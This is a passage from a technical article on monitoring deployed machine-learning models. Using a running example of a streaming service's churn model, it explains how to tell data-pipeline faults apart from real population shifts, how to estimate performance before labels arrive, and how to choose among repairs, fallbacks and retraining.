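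For variables that do have effects, they prove that the data determine how often each kind of anomaly occurs, except in special cases such as an arrow with no actual influence. The proof assumes a known graph without hidden common causes, polynomial relationships with Gaussian noise, known distributions for both normal and anomalous values, and anomalies that occur independently. Even under these assumptions, the result covers only overall rates, so a single row can remain ambiguous, as with the subscriber who saved nothing.

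Deployed models easily violate another assumption, that nothing depends on the recorded value. The streaming service calculates risk scores from X* and sends discounts based on them, so both change after a failed join exactly as they would after a real fall in listening. An engineer who counted them as effects of listening would mistake every recording fault for a real change. She should use only effects of the listening itself, preferably ones that occur before the service acts on the score.

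### An algorithm for single anomalies

Suhr and colleagues' algorithm, CALI, labels the anomalies in a table of data:

1. Predict each variable from its direct causes, using median regression so that a few anomalies have little influence. Estimate how widely normal values scatter around the prediction.
2. Start by assuming that every value is normal.
3. For each suspicious value, suppose that the recording is wrong. Draw 100 plausible true values from what its causes predict, and calculate how well they fit the recorded effects.
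4. Compare this fit with the alternative, in which the value and any odd-looking effects each changed for real. Label the value a measurement anomaly if that explanation is better by more than a penalty for adding an anomaly.
5. Label the remaining values that fit badly as mechanistic anomalies if the improvement exceeds the penalty.

The comparison in the fourth step favours explanations in which fewer things went wrong. A wrongly recorded zero is inconsistent with the values of both its causes and its effects. One recording error explains both inconsistencies; without it, several mechanisms would have to have changed at once.

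On simulated data with three variables, CALI did nearly as well as a search through every possible combination of anomalies, and took 48 seconds instead of 20 minutes. With 15 variables and anomalies in 10% of rows, its F1 score was as high as 0.8 when the anomalies moved values by four standard deviations or more, even though it had to find the anomalous rows itself. (F1 combines missed causes and false alarms, and 1 is perfect.)

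The results on real measurements depended on the size of the anomalies. On data from a light tunnel with known physical causes, CALI ranked close to 90% of the true root causes at the top when it had the correct graph. On protein measurements from human immune cells, where the anomalies were weak, it ranked only 19% at the top. It correctly identified the type of 86% of the causes it found in the protein data, compared with 50% for guessing. The researchers created the measurement anomalies in both datasets by overwriting single values, so neither test included a naturally occurring recording fault.

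Errors in the graph hurt performance much as they had in earlier experiments. For medium-strength anomalies in the light tunnel, deleting 20 arrows reduced performance by 15 percentage points, reversing 20 reduced it by 14, and adding 20 did no harm. Learning the graph from data worked badly. Even with clean data, only 10% to 14% of the arrows the discovery method produced were correct, which is a good reason to draw the graph by hand.

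The researchers also ran CALI on 5,000 New York taxi trips. One record showed a trip of 9.4 miles in 12 seconds, with a $2.50 fare and almost identical start and end points. CALI labelled the distance a measurement anomaly. It labelled two $52 fares mechanistic, and these were the flat fare for trips to or from JFK airport, a real difference in how the price was set. These labels are convincing, but the researchers picked the examples from the cases in which CALI was most confident, and nobody knows how many of its other labels were right.

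A much simpler rule also did well in some tests. It calls an anomaly a recording error if none of the variable's effects look unusual. CALI was far more accurate than this rule when anomalies were weak, but lost its advantage when they were extreme. For a large shift, an engineer may therefore only need to check whether the variable's effects also changed.

### From single rows to a whole window

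CALI assumes that most data is normal and anomalies are rare. A failed join that damages 30% of rows violates that assumption, and the algorithm could learn to treat the zeros as normal. An engineer can avoid this by fitting the normal relationships only on the reference window. The penalty is also a poor fit, because it treats each anomaly as a separate rare event, whereas one failed join damages thousands of rows at once. The published accuracy figures are therefore weak evidence of how well CALI would work when a whole window shifts.

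The reasoning about effects does carry over, and it becomes more powerful because weak evidence from many subscribers adds up. The next table continues the example with the earlier rates of leaving, 40% for people who don't listen and 5% for those who do.

| | Reference window | Join fails for a random 30% | A random 30% stop listening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded at zero | 5% | 33.5% | 33.5% |
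| Save a song | 38.1% | 38.1% | 27.3% |
| Save a song, among those recorded at zero | 2% | 34.3% | 2% |
| Leave | 6.8% | 6.8% | 16.7% |
| Leave, among those recorded at zero | 40% | 10.2% | 40% |

If the join failed, the share of subscribers who save songs stays the same, but the relationship between saving songs and recorded listening changes. If subscribers stopped listening, the share falls and the relationship stays the same. Among 1,000 subscribers with zero recorded listening, about 343 save a song if the join failed, compared with 20 if subscribers stopped listening.

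This comparison assumes that people who listen still save songs at the old rate. If the release that broke the join also hid the save button, saves would fall along with recorded listening, and the fault would look like a real change. Barboza and colleagues point out more generally that when a common cause is unrecorded, observational data can't show that the underlying causal relationship has stayed the same. Suhr and colleagues found that hidden variables reduced CALI's performance only slightly, but those variables were ordinary influences on the data, not the source of the anomaly.

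### Rerunning code and reading the pipeline's records

The most direct check on the code is to run the old version on the new raw data. If the share at zero drops back to 5%, the new code or its configuration caused the shift.

If the share stays at 33.5%, there could still be a recording fault. The old code would also fail to match subscribers if someone had changed the format of the identifiers in one of the tables, and it can't recover events that a phone app never sent. A replay can therefore show that the new code is at fault, but not that people stopped listening. It also needs the old lookup tables and settings, because running the old code with today's tables doesn't fully reproduce the old pipeline.

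Join records can help separate a recording fault from a real change when both happen at once. In the mixture described earlier, the match flag shows that 20% of joins failed. Among subscribers whose join succeeded, 16.9% have zero recorded listening instead of the usual 5%, so some people did stop listening. Leest and colleagues point out that the successful rows represent everyone only if join failure is unrelated to who the subscribers are. If the join fails mainly for new accounts, and new subscribers listen less, listening will seem to rise in the remaining rows. The flag can also be wrong, because it counts a join as successful even when it matches a subscriber to an empty log.

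Zhou, Balakrishnan and Lipton (2022), in *Domain Adaptation under Missingness Shift*, show how much such a flag matters. They study data that differ between two settings only in which values are missing. With flags, the difference reduces to covariate shift. Without them, values that go missing at random and appear as zeros change P(Y | X*), and the best linear model from the old setting can do arbitrarily worse in the new one than always predicting the average. They also prove that the best predictor for the new setting can be worked out even if the number of missing values is unknown. But the proof assumes that people behave the same way in both settings, which the engineer doesn't yet know.

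Freshness records can make a real change look like a recording fault. If a table of listening totals goes two weeks without a refresh, it hides any real decline in that time. The next refresh then adds two weeks of change in one night. The drop is real, and the table's age explains only why it appeared so suddenly.

### Looking at the same people another way

A second measurement of the same quantity can quickly distinguish a recording fault from a real change. The service's audio servers, for example, keep their own record of what they sent to each account. If the join failed for a random 30% of subscribers, then 85% of those recorded at zero were actually listening. An engineer could check by hand ten of the subscribers recorded at zero. If the join had failed this way, the chance that all ten had streamed nothing would be less than one in a hundred million. Identifying a mixture of causes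 would take more lookups.

The second measurement also has flaws. The server records leave out people who play downloaded songs, so the engineer should check how well the two sources agreed in the reference window. When two sources disagree, at least one is wrong, but the engineer needs a third source or knowledge of the systems to tell which. Agreement can also mislead, because two counts that come from the phone app's event logger will both fall if the logger breaks.

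Without a second measurement, the engineer can use variables that describe the same people but don't pass through the suspect step. Leest and colleagues use such variables to estimate how the population has changed while part of the pipeline is broken, and compare them to the negative controls of experimental science. A control is useful here only if it would respond to the suspected change. Age and country come from a different table, but they stay the same when a random 30% of people stop listening, so finding them unchanged doesn't show that the join failed. Saved songs are a better choice. Leest and colleagues acknowledge that weighting by user attributes captures a different mix of users, but not a change in activity among similar users.

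The pattern across groups is another clue. In one of the focus groups held by Leest and colleagues, a team saw every subgroup shift at once, though with different symptoms, and correctly took this as an early sign of an internal fault, which turned out to be an outage in an upstream system. External events are often more local, like a national holiday that affects sales in one country. But an outage of the whole app would also affect every group, and a recording fault may affect only one type of phone. A more informative clue is whether the shift follows a technical boundary, such as an app version, or a social one, such as a school holiday.

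### Timing

*Distinguishing Process Change, Instrument Fault and Data-Path Corruption in Streaming Telemetry*, a 2026 benchmark for sensor data, combines a very simple model of the measured quantity with a limit on how fast that quantity can change. A large water tank can't empty in a second, so a reading that drops to zero in a second must come from the sensor or from the path the data took. Music listening has no such firm limit, since an outage can stop everyone at once. But a third of subscribers don't lose interest in music at the same moment, so a drop that sudden must have a sudden cause. Most sudden causes, such as outages, show up in other records.

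When a company releases code often, a release just before the shift is only weak evidence that the release caused it. If the company releases code five times a day at regular intervals, any shift will have a release in the five hours before it. Undoing the release is a better test because the engineer chooses the timing. Undoing it on a random half of the servers is better still, because outside events affect both halves equally.

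A release can reduce recorded listening by breaking either the recording of plays or the play button. People actually listen less only in the second case. Recorded listening recovers after a rollback in both cases, so a successful rollback does not distinguish them. Saved songs or server records can show which one happened.

### Later labels

Leaving is also an effect of listening, so labels give the same kind of evidence as saved songs, but later. In the example, 10.2% of subscribers recorded at zero leave if the join failed, and 40% leave if they really stopped listening. In the music-streaming case that Leest and colleagues use, labels take 37 days to arrive, because the model scores subscriptions a week before they expire and subscribers then have 30 days to renew.

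Labels show whether subscribers were really at risk of leaving, but not necessarily whether their listening really fell. Suppose a random 30% of subscribers stop listening because they are on holiday, and they are no more likely to leave than anyone else. Their outcomes would be exactly the same if a failed join had only made them appear to stop, even though nothing is broken. Discounts also distort the comparison by keeping some people who would have left, so the cleanest labels come from a group that received none. A faulty join may also corrupt the labels themselves.

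Until some evidence of this kind is available, "cannot determine" remains the right answer.

### Google Flu Trends

Google Flu Trends used the frequency of certain search terms to estimate how many Americans were seeing a doctor for flu-like illness. For the week of January 13, 2013, it estimated 10.56%, while the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) reported 4.52%, according to eWeek's *Google Refining Flu Spread Methodology as Flu Season Approaches*.

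The CDC's figures, which came from medical providers, were a second measurement of the same quantity. They showed that flu had not risen as much as the searches suggested, but not why the searches had risen. Google concluded in *Google Disease Trends* (Copeland, Romano and colleagues, 2013) that its algorithm was vulnerable to unusual surges in flu searches, which it attributed to worried people reacting to heavy news coverage.

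Outside researchers found that the errors were probably due at least in part to changes in Google's search service, and *Google Flu Trends Still Appears Sick*, their follow-up on the next flu season, repeats that finding. Google had announced in June 2011 that it now suggested additional search terms, and in February 2012 that searches for symptoms such as a fever now returned possible diagnoses. Either change could make the same amount of illness produce more flu searches.

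The timing favours the researchers' explanation, at least for part of the error. The estimates were too high in 100 of the 108 weeks from late August 2011, a period that began long before the news coverage of early 2013. Searches for flu treatments and for how to tell flu from a cold, which the new features might encourage, also rose and fell with the errors. But Google reported 86 changes to its search service in June and July 2012 alone, so almost any error would have followed some change. News coverage could also have added to an error that already existed.

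Here, X is the amount of flu and X* is the volume of searches. Both explanations change P(X* | X). The news explanation is an external change in people's behaviour, but it affects how flu is recorded, not how much flu there is. An engineer who assumed that every external change was a change in X would have looked for an epidemic.

Google could have tested the two explanations by withholding the new search features from a random group of users. Both groups would have seen the same news, so any difference in their flu searches would have come from the features. Outsiders couldn't even rerun the original calculation, because Google never published the 45 search terms it used.

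## Estimating the harm and choosing repairs before labels arrive

Labels for the streaming service's model take 37 days to arrive, and a broken feature can misdirect many discounts in that time. To decide how urgently to act, an engineer needs to estimate the model's current performance without labels, which requires knowing what caused the shift.

In the running example, the model predicts a 40% risk of leaving for subscribers recorded as inactive and 5% for the others. Its Brier score (lower is better) is 0.086 in the reference window. The last column of this table adds a case in which listening really falls, leaving 600 of every 1,000 subscribers inactive, and the join also fails for a random half of all subscribers.

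| | Listening falls | Join fails | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded as inactive | 60% | 60% | 80% |
| True Brier score | 0.163 | 0.135 | 0.188 |
| Estimate by importance weighting | 0.163 | 0.163 | 0.202 |
| Estimate by optimal transport | 0.135 | 0.135 | 0.160 |

Importance weighting, which reweights the labelled reference rows, assumes that P(Y | X*) hasn't changed, which here means that 40% of people recorded as inactive still leave. The assumption holds if listening fell but not if the join failed.

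Optimal transport moves the labels instead. Decker, Thon and colleagues (2024), in *Explanatory Model Monitoring to Understand the Effects of Feature Shifts on Performance*, use it as follows:

1. Measure the distance between every reference row and every current row.
2. Find the pairing of the two sets of rows with the smallest total distance.
3. Give each current row the label of its reference partner.
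4. Score the model's current predictions against these borrowed labels.

In the example, the method has to use labels from active reference subscribers, of whom only 5% left, for 400 current rows with zero activity. The resulting estimate is correct if the subscribers in those rows are still listening and the join lost their plays, but too optimistic if they stopped listening. The method assumes that the shift changed the inputs but not the outcomes, as when dirt on a camera lens changes a picture but not the object in front of it. For losses between 0 and 1, Decker and colleagues prove that the estimated loss is within 2ε of the true loss if the shift changes each row's outcome probabilities by at most ε.

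Leest and colleagues demonstrate the problem on the music-streaming data. They changed the current window in three ways and estimated the F1 score of a model that predicts who will leave. The table shows the average error of each estimate over 30 random draws.

| Change in the current window | Assume F1 is unchanged | Importance weighting | Optimal transport |
|---|---|---|---|
| More subscribers with low activity | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
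| Activity set to zero for a random half | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

When both changes happened, each method did worse than assuming nothing had changed. The two changes probably moved F1 in opposite directions, since the score changed less with both than with either alone.

### Recreating the current conditions on labelled data

Leest and colleagues avoid choosing between the two assumptions by treating the pipeline and the population separately:

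1. Use the pipeline's records to find which steps changed between the windows.
2. Recreate each of those faults on the labelled reference rows, at the rate at which it now occurs.
3. Reweight the rows to match the current population, using only variables that the faults left comparable between the windows.
4. Run the model on the altered rows and score its predictions against the known labels, counting each row by its weight.

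In the last column of the first table, the match flag shows that half of the joins failed. Among subscribers whose join succeeded, 60% are inactive, compared with 20% before. Because the failures were random, these subscribers are representative of all subscribers. The engineer therefore gives each inactive reference subscriber a weight of 3 and each active one a weight of 0.5, then sets activity to zero for a random half of the rows. The resulting estimate is 0.188, which matches the true score.

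The third step uses the weights P_E(A) / P_R(A), where A is the set of comparable variables, E is the current window, and R is the reference window. The weights reproduce a population change only as far as A captures it.

To decide what to repair, the engineer repeats the test with one fault left out. The repair gain is the score with that fault removed minus the score with all faults present:

repair gain of fault j = V(current population, all faults except j) − V(current population, all faults)

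V is any score for which higher is better, so the Brier score's sign is reversed. Repairing the join would improve the Brier score from 0.188 to 0.163, a gain of about 0.025. In the reference population, the same repair would gain 0.049. The gain has halved because half as many subscribers are active, and a failed join doesn't harm the records of subscribers who weren't listening.

Each repair leaves every other fault in place, so the gains from separate repairs don't necessarily add up. If two faults each erase the same feature, repairing only one gains nothing, so it makes sense to test the two repairs together.

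### Reproducing six kinds of fault

Leest and colleagues use the records listed earlier for six common failures to reproduce each one:

| Fault | How to reproduce it on reference rows |
|---|---|
| Missing field | blank the field in randomly chosen rows, then fill the gaps as the pipeline does |
| Failed join | blank all the features from the joined table together, then fill them |
| Stale snapshot | replace the features with values from an older copy of the table |
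| Event lag | drop the most recent events and recompute the features |
| Changed mapping | convert the old raw inputs as the pipeline converts them now |
| Workflow update | assign code versions at their current rates, then convert the raw inputs as each version does |

When the engineer blanks values in the reference data to match the current missing rate, she has to account for those already missing. If a field was missing in 10% of reference rows and is missing in 40% now, she should blank a third of the remaining values, because 10% + 1/3 × 90% = 40%. For a field that comes from a join, she should measure the missing rate only where the join succeeded, so that she doesn't count failed joins twice.

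For a stale table, she should draw ages from the same weekday. If a reference prediction dates from May 20 and the drawn age is 14 days, she looks up the features in the copy of the table from May 6. This works only if the service keeps old copies.

Event lag varies over the day, so she should use the lag typical of the time of day of each prediction. Suppose a feature counts plays in the past hour, and events arrive ten minutes late. For a prediction at 6:00 pm, she should count plays from 5:00 to 5:50. Moving the start of the window back to 4:50 as well would count a full hour of plays, but the delayed pipeline has only 50 minutes of them.

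For the last two faults, she doesn't need the new code. She can estimate P(X* | Z), the distribution of the feature given its raw inputs Z, from current rows and sample from it for each reference row. If the pipeline now converts payment method 17 to "other" in 90% of cases, she changes 90% of the reference rows with that method to "other".

### One missing field in five rows

Leest and colleagues illustrate the method with five rows from each window. Age is missing in three of the five current rows, and the pipeline fills the gaps with 33. The table shows the reference rows after the same treatment.

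| Age before | Age after | Country | Activity | Left? | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 34 | 34 | Netherlands | 21 | no | 0.55 |
| 45 | 33 | Germany | 2 | yes | 1.35 |
| 51 | 33 | Netherlands | 14 | no | 0.70 |
| 27 | 27 | Germany | 5 | yes | 1.65 |
| 38 | 33 | Netherlands | 11 | no | 0.75 |

The weights come from country and activity, which the fault didn't affect. Germans make up 40% of the reference rows but 60% of the current ones, and the weights of the two German reference rows add up to 3 out of 5, or 60%. Average activity is 10.6 in the reference rows and 7.0 in the current ones. The weighted reference average is 8.1, so the weights match the current population only approximately.

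Suppose the model classifies all five subscribers correctly with their real ages, but misclassifies the 45-year-old who left when her age is changed to 33. Its accuracy is then 80% if every row counts equally, and 1 − 1.35/5 = 73% with the weights. The repair gain is therefore 27 percentage points in the current population, compared with 20 in the old one, because subscribers like her have become more common.

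### Tests with injected faults

Leest and colleagues measured the method's accuracy by injecting faults into real data whose populations already differed between the windows. They used the twelve public tasks in TableShift, a benchmark of shifts between groups such as regions, along with the subscriber data, New York taxi trips and LendingClub loans. They tested linear models, boosted trees and neural networks.

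The faults covered all six kinds. For example, some removed one feature from half or all of the rows, others froze the table of listening activity for one or two weeks, and others delayed taxi events by up to 20 minutes. The loan data lacked the history needed to test stale tables and late events, so those tests used only the subscriber and taxi data.

These are the average errors in estimating current performance, in percentage points, when the fault was a missing field or a failed join:

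| Estimate | TableShift, F1 | Subscribers, F1 | Loans, F1 | Loans, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assume no change | 4.81 | 11.21 | 2.90 | 6.71 |
| Importance weighting | 3.99 | 9.87 | 3.45 | 1.80 |
| Optimal transport | 12.22 | 15.71 | 4.22 | 1.61 |
| Reweight the population only | 3.80 | 9.51 | 3.29 | 3.00 |
| Recreate the faults only | 3.95 | 10.23 | 3.08 | 5.60 |
| Do both | 2.63 | 6.84 | 3.39 | 1.46 |

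Doing both gave the smallest error in most tests, including those with other faults. When mappings changed in the taxi data, the error in estimated R², the share of variation that the model explains, was about 0.70 with importance weighting and 0.05 with the full method. When the subscriber data came from a stale table, the error in estimated F1 was 17 points with importance weighting, 11 points when assuming no change, and 8.5 points with the full method.

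The loan data are the main exception. When values were missing, assuming no change gave the best estimate of F1, and when mappings had changed, recreating the faults alone did. F1 had moved by only about three points in these tests, so the full method had little to correct, and its own errors probably outweighed the benefit. It still gave the best estimates of accuracy on the same loans. The full method clearly helped with the subscriber model, but its estimates of F1 were still off by almost seven points on average, which is too much to detect a small decline.

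Population weights improved the estimates of repair gain for every combination of dataset, fault type and metric. For missing values in the subscriber data, testing the repair on the old population gave an average error of 2.36 points in the estimated F1 gain, while testing it on the reweighted population gave an average error of 1.55 points. The actual gains averaged 3.25 points in size, so the method can separate a valuable repair from a worthless one but cannot reliably rank two similar repairs.

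In the TableShift tasks, errors grew as the two populations became more different. Adding the current outcomes to the weighting variables, which is impossible before labels arrive, further reduced the errors in F1 and accuracy. The comparable inputs therefore did not capture all of the population change.

Another test combined four faults and varied how many of them were identified for the method. Errors grew with the number of unidentified faults, but even with only one identified, the method estimated current performance better than importance weighting did on every dataset and metric. Its estimates of repair gain were more accurate than assuming no gain, even when the only fault identified was the one being repaired. Population weighting also helped more as more faults were identified, probably because unidentified faults distort the weights. The amount by which it reduced the relative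 error in current performance rose from 13 percentage points to 17 with all four identified.

### Twelve weeks of the subscriber model

Leest and colleagues also followed the subscriber model through twelve weeks of data with five injected faults. The faults were missing age values, a failed join to the profile table, a stale activity table, a changed payment mapping, and an update that changed the units of money. A statistical test flagged the changed steps each week, and they estimated the gains from repairs in weeks 6, 9 and 12.

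In week 6, the failed profile join was the most widespread fault and affected a substantial share of subscribers, but repairing it would have gained little. Repairing the changed payment mapping would have gained the most, according to both the estimate and the later measurement with real outcomes.

In week 9, correcting the units of money produced by far the largest measured gain. The full method identified this repair as the best one, although it underestimated the gain. Without population weights, the method estimated a slightly negative gain, so an engineer would not have made the repair based on that estimate.

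In week 12, refreshing the stale activity table would have lowered F1. The model would have flagged fewer subscribers who stayed but missed more who left, and the second effect was larger. This is a poor reason to leave the table stale, because the engineer could refresh it and then lower the threshold at which the model flags a subscriber, using the same altered reference rows to choose the new threshold.

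The method's average error over the twelve weeks was lower than that of importance weighting, but it missed a sharp drop in performance in week 8. The drop occurred even without the injected faults, and the share of subscribers who left had nearly doubled since the week before. Nobody has established why. Because labels take 37 days to arrive, the service would have learned of the drop in about week 13.

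### What the tests leave out

Leest and colleagues simulated every fault and, except in the test with hidden faults, gave the method a correct list of them. They never gave it a wrong list, such as one that included a failed join when listening had really fallen, so the results depend on diagnosing the faults correctly first. The missing values and failed joins occurred at random, whereas a real fault may affect mostly new accounts or one type of phone. The pipelines also had few steps between the source tables and the features, and all the data were tabular.

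The method misses any change in P(Y | X) alone, such as one caused by a rival's price cut. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) explains that better monitoring of the inputs can't help, because if P(X) stays the same, so does the distribution of anything a monitor computes from X, whatever happens to the outcomes. In that paper's tests, none of the monitoring metrics moved in any window when only P(Y | X) changed.

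Partial outcomes can give an earlier warning. The service scores subscribers a week before their subscriptions expire, and many of those who stay presumably renew within days of the expiry date. Comparing the share who have renewed after two weeks with the share at the same point in the reference window could show the effect of a rival's price cut about three weeks before the full labels do.

### Other estimators that work without labels

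Most newer estimators use the model's own predicted risks, which show how often it should be right if they are calibrated. Białek, Kivimäki and colleagues (2024), in *Estimating Model Performance Under Covariate Shift Without Labels*, estimate a score as the average over current rows of

c · m(ŷ, 1) + (1 − c) · m(ŷ, 0)

where c is the recalibrated risk and m(ŷ, y) is the score for prediction ŷ if the outcome is y. Their method, PAPE, uses importance weights to recalibrate the risks for the current population. They tested it on 959 combinations of census data and models, and measured errors in units of the random variation expected in a sample of 2,000 rows. The average error for accuracy was 0.97 with PAPE, 1.04 with importance weighting and 1.62 when they assumed no change. Random variation alone would give about 0.8, so PAPE came close to the best possible result.

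PAPE assumes that P(Y | X*) is unchanged. After the failed join, it would still estimate that 40% of people with zero recorded activity will leave. Calculating the Brier score from that estimate gives 0.163, the same wrong answer as importance weighting. Leest and colleagues didn't include PAPE in their comparison, so nobody has measured how much accuracy it loses when real faults and population changes occur together.

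Other recent methods improve the calibration or the weights. *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues, 2026) calibrates each class separately, because models tend to be overconfident about common classes and underconfident about rare ones. This reduced the estimation error by 43% in real-world image classification, and it might also suit the streaming service, where few subscribers leave. *Entropic Projection Alignment* (Amoukou, Albini and colleagues, 2026) looks for the smallest reweighting of the reference rows that matches the current histogram of every feature and of the model's predictions. The paper reports errors 30% to 70% smaller than those of earlier methods, but warns that no reweighting can work if no single model would do well in both windows. These weights could replace the simpler ones in the method of Leest and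 colleagues if the histograms leave out the damaged features.

Kivimäki, Nurminen and colleagues (2025) found in *Confidence-based Estimators for Predictive Performance in Model Monitoring* that averaging the model's confidence often beat more complicated methods, though the best choice depended heavily on the case. Confidence can also mislead. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) points out that agreement between models can increase even when their predictions are consistently wrong, and adds a large general-purpose model as a second reference. A second model would help little with a failed join if it used the same broken feature.

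Lenders have a further problem because they see repayment outcomes only for the loans they approved. Ulichney and Coston (2026), in *Beyond the Training Distribution*, correct for this selection and for a changed population at the same time, assuming that the recorded features explain who was selected. On hospital records, their estimates were closer to the truth than those from methods that corrected for only one. The streaming service could use the same approach if it sends discounts to the subscribers most at risk, since it never sees what they would have done without one.

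*Incremental Uncertainty-aware Performance Monitoring with Active Labeling Intervention* (2025) presents a method for shifts that build up gradually. The method links each period to the next by optimal transport, measures the uncertainty of its performance estimate, and collects a few labels when that uncertainty is high. A company that can buy labels, for instance by having experts check some predictions, can use the method to decide when labels are worth the money.

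### Choosing a response

An engineer can repair a fault, switch to a fallback, retrain the model or wait. A fallback might be an older model or a simple rule that doesn't use the damaged feature. Whether it helps also depends on the cause of the shift. Suppose the service's fallback gives every subscriber the old average risk of 12%. If only the join has failed, the fallback has a Brier score of 0.106, which is better than the model's 0.135. If listening has fallen too, the fallback scores 0.212 and the model 0.188, so switching would make predictions worse. The engineer can check this before switching by running the fallback on the same altered and reweighted reference rows.

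Retraining is slow to help when labels are late. Until new outcomes arrive, she can only retrain on old ones, reweighted to the current population, which contain no information about a change in P(Y | X). Dasari (2026), in *When to Retrain*, simulated retraining on a limited budget while the old model kept serving. For models that stayed fixed between retrainings, retraining on a regular schedule worked better than retraining in response to alarms, whether the change was sudden or gradual. Random noise set off the alarms based on error rate, which used up most of the budget before the real change came. The simulations assumed that labels arrived immediately, so alarms would probably do even worse with a 37-day delay.

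*Retraining as Approximate Bayesian Inference* (2026) proposes retraining when

P(shift) > cost of retraining needlessly / cost of keeping an outdated model

If a needless retraining costs $5,000 and an outdated model would lose $50,000, a 10% chance of a lasting change in people's behaviour is enough to justify retraining. The chance of a data fault, such as a broken join, should not count towards that 10%, because retraining on the faulty data would do harm even if it were free.

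With the estimates from this section, she can choose in the following order:

1. Switch to a fallback at once if it scores clearly better than the current model under the recreated conditions. This doesn't repair anything, but it limits the harm while someone does.
2. Repair the fault with the largest gain for the work involved, then run the tests again, since the other gains may have changed. Keep rows with known faults out of the training data until someone has corrected them.
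3. Retrain if a candidate model does better on the repaired and reweighted reference rows, or if new labels show that P(Y | X) has changed and the cost rule favours it. In the example with both changes, repairing the join brings the Brier score to 0.163. Retraining can't improve it further with the same inputs, because the model's risks are already correct.
4. Wait if the cause is temporary, or if the evidence is unclear and the likely loss before the labels arrive is smaller than the cost of acting. Set a date for looking again, and use the time to collect early renewals or a few extra labels.
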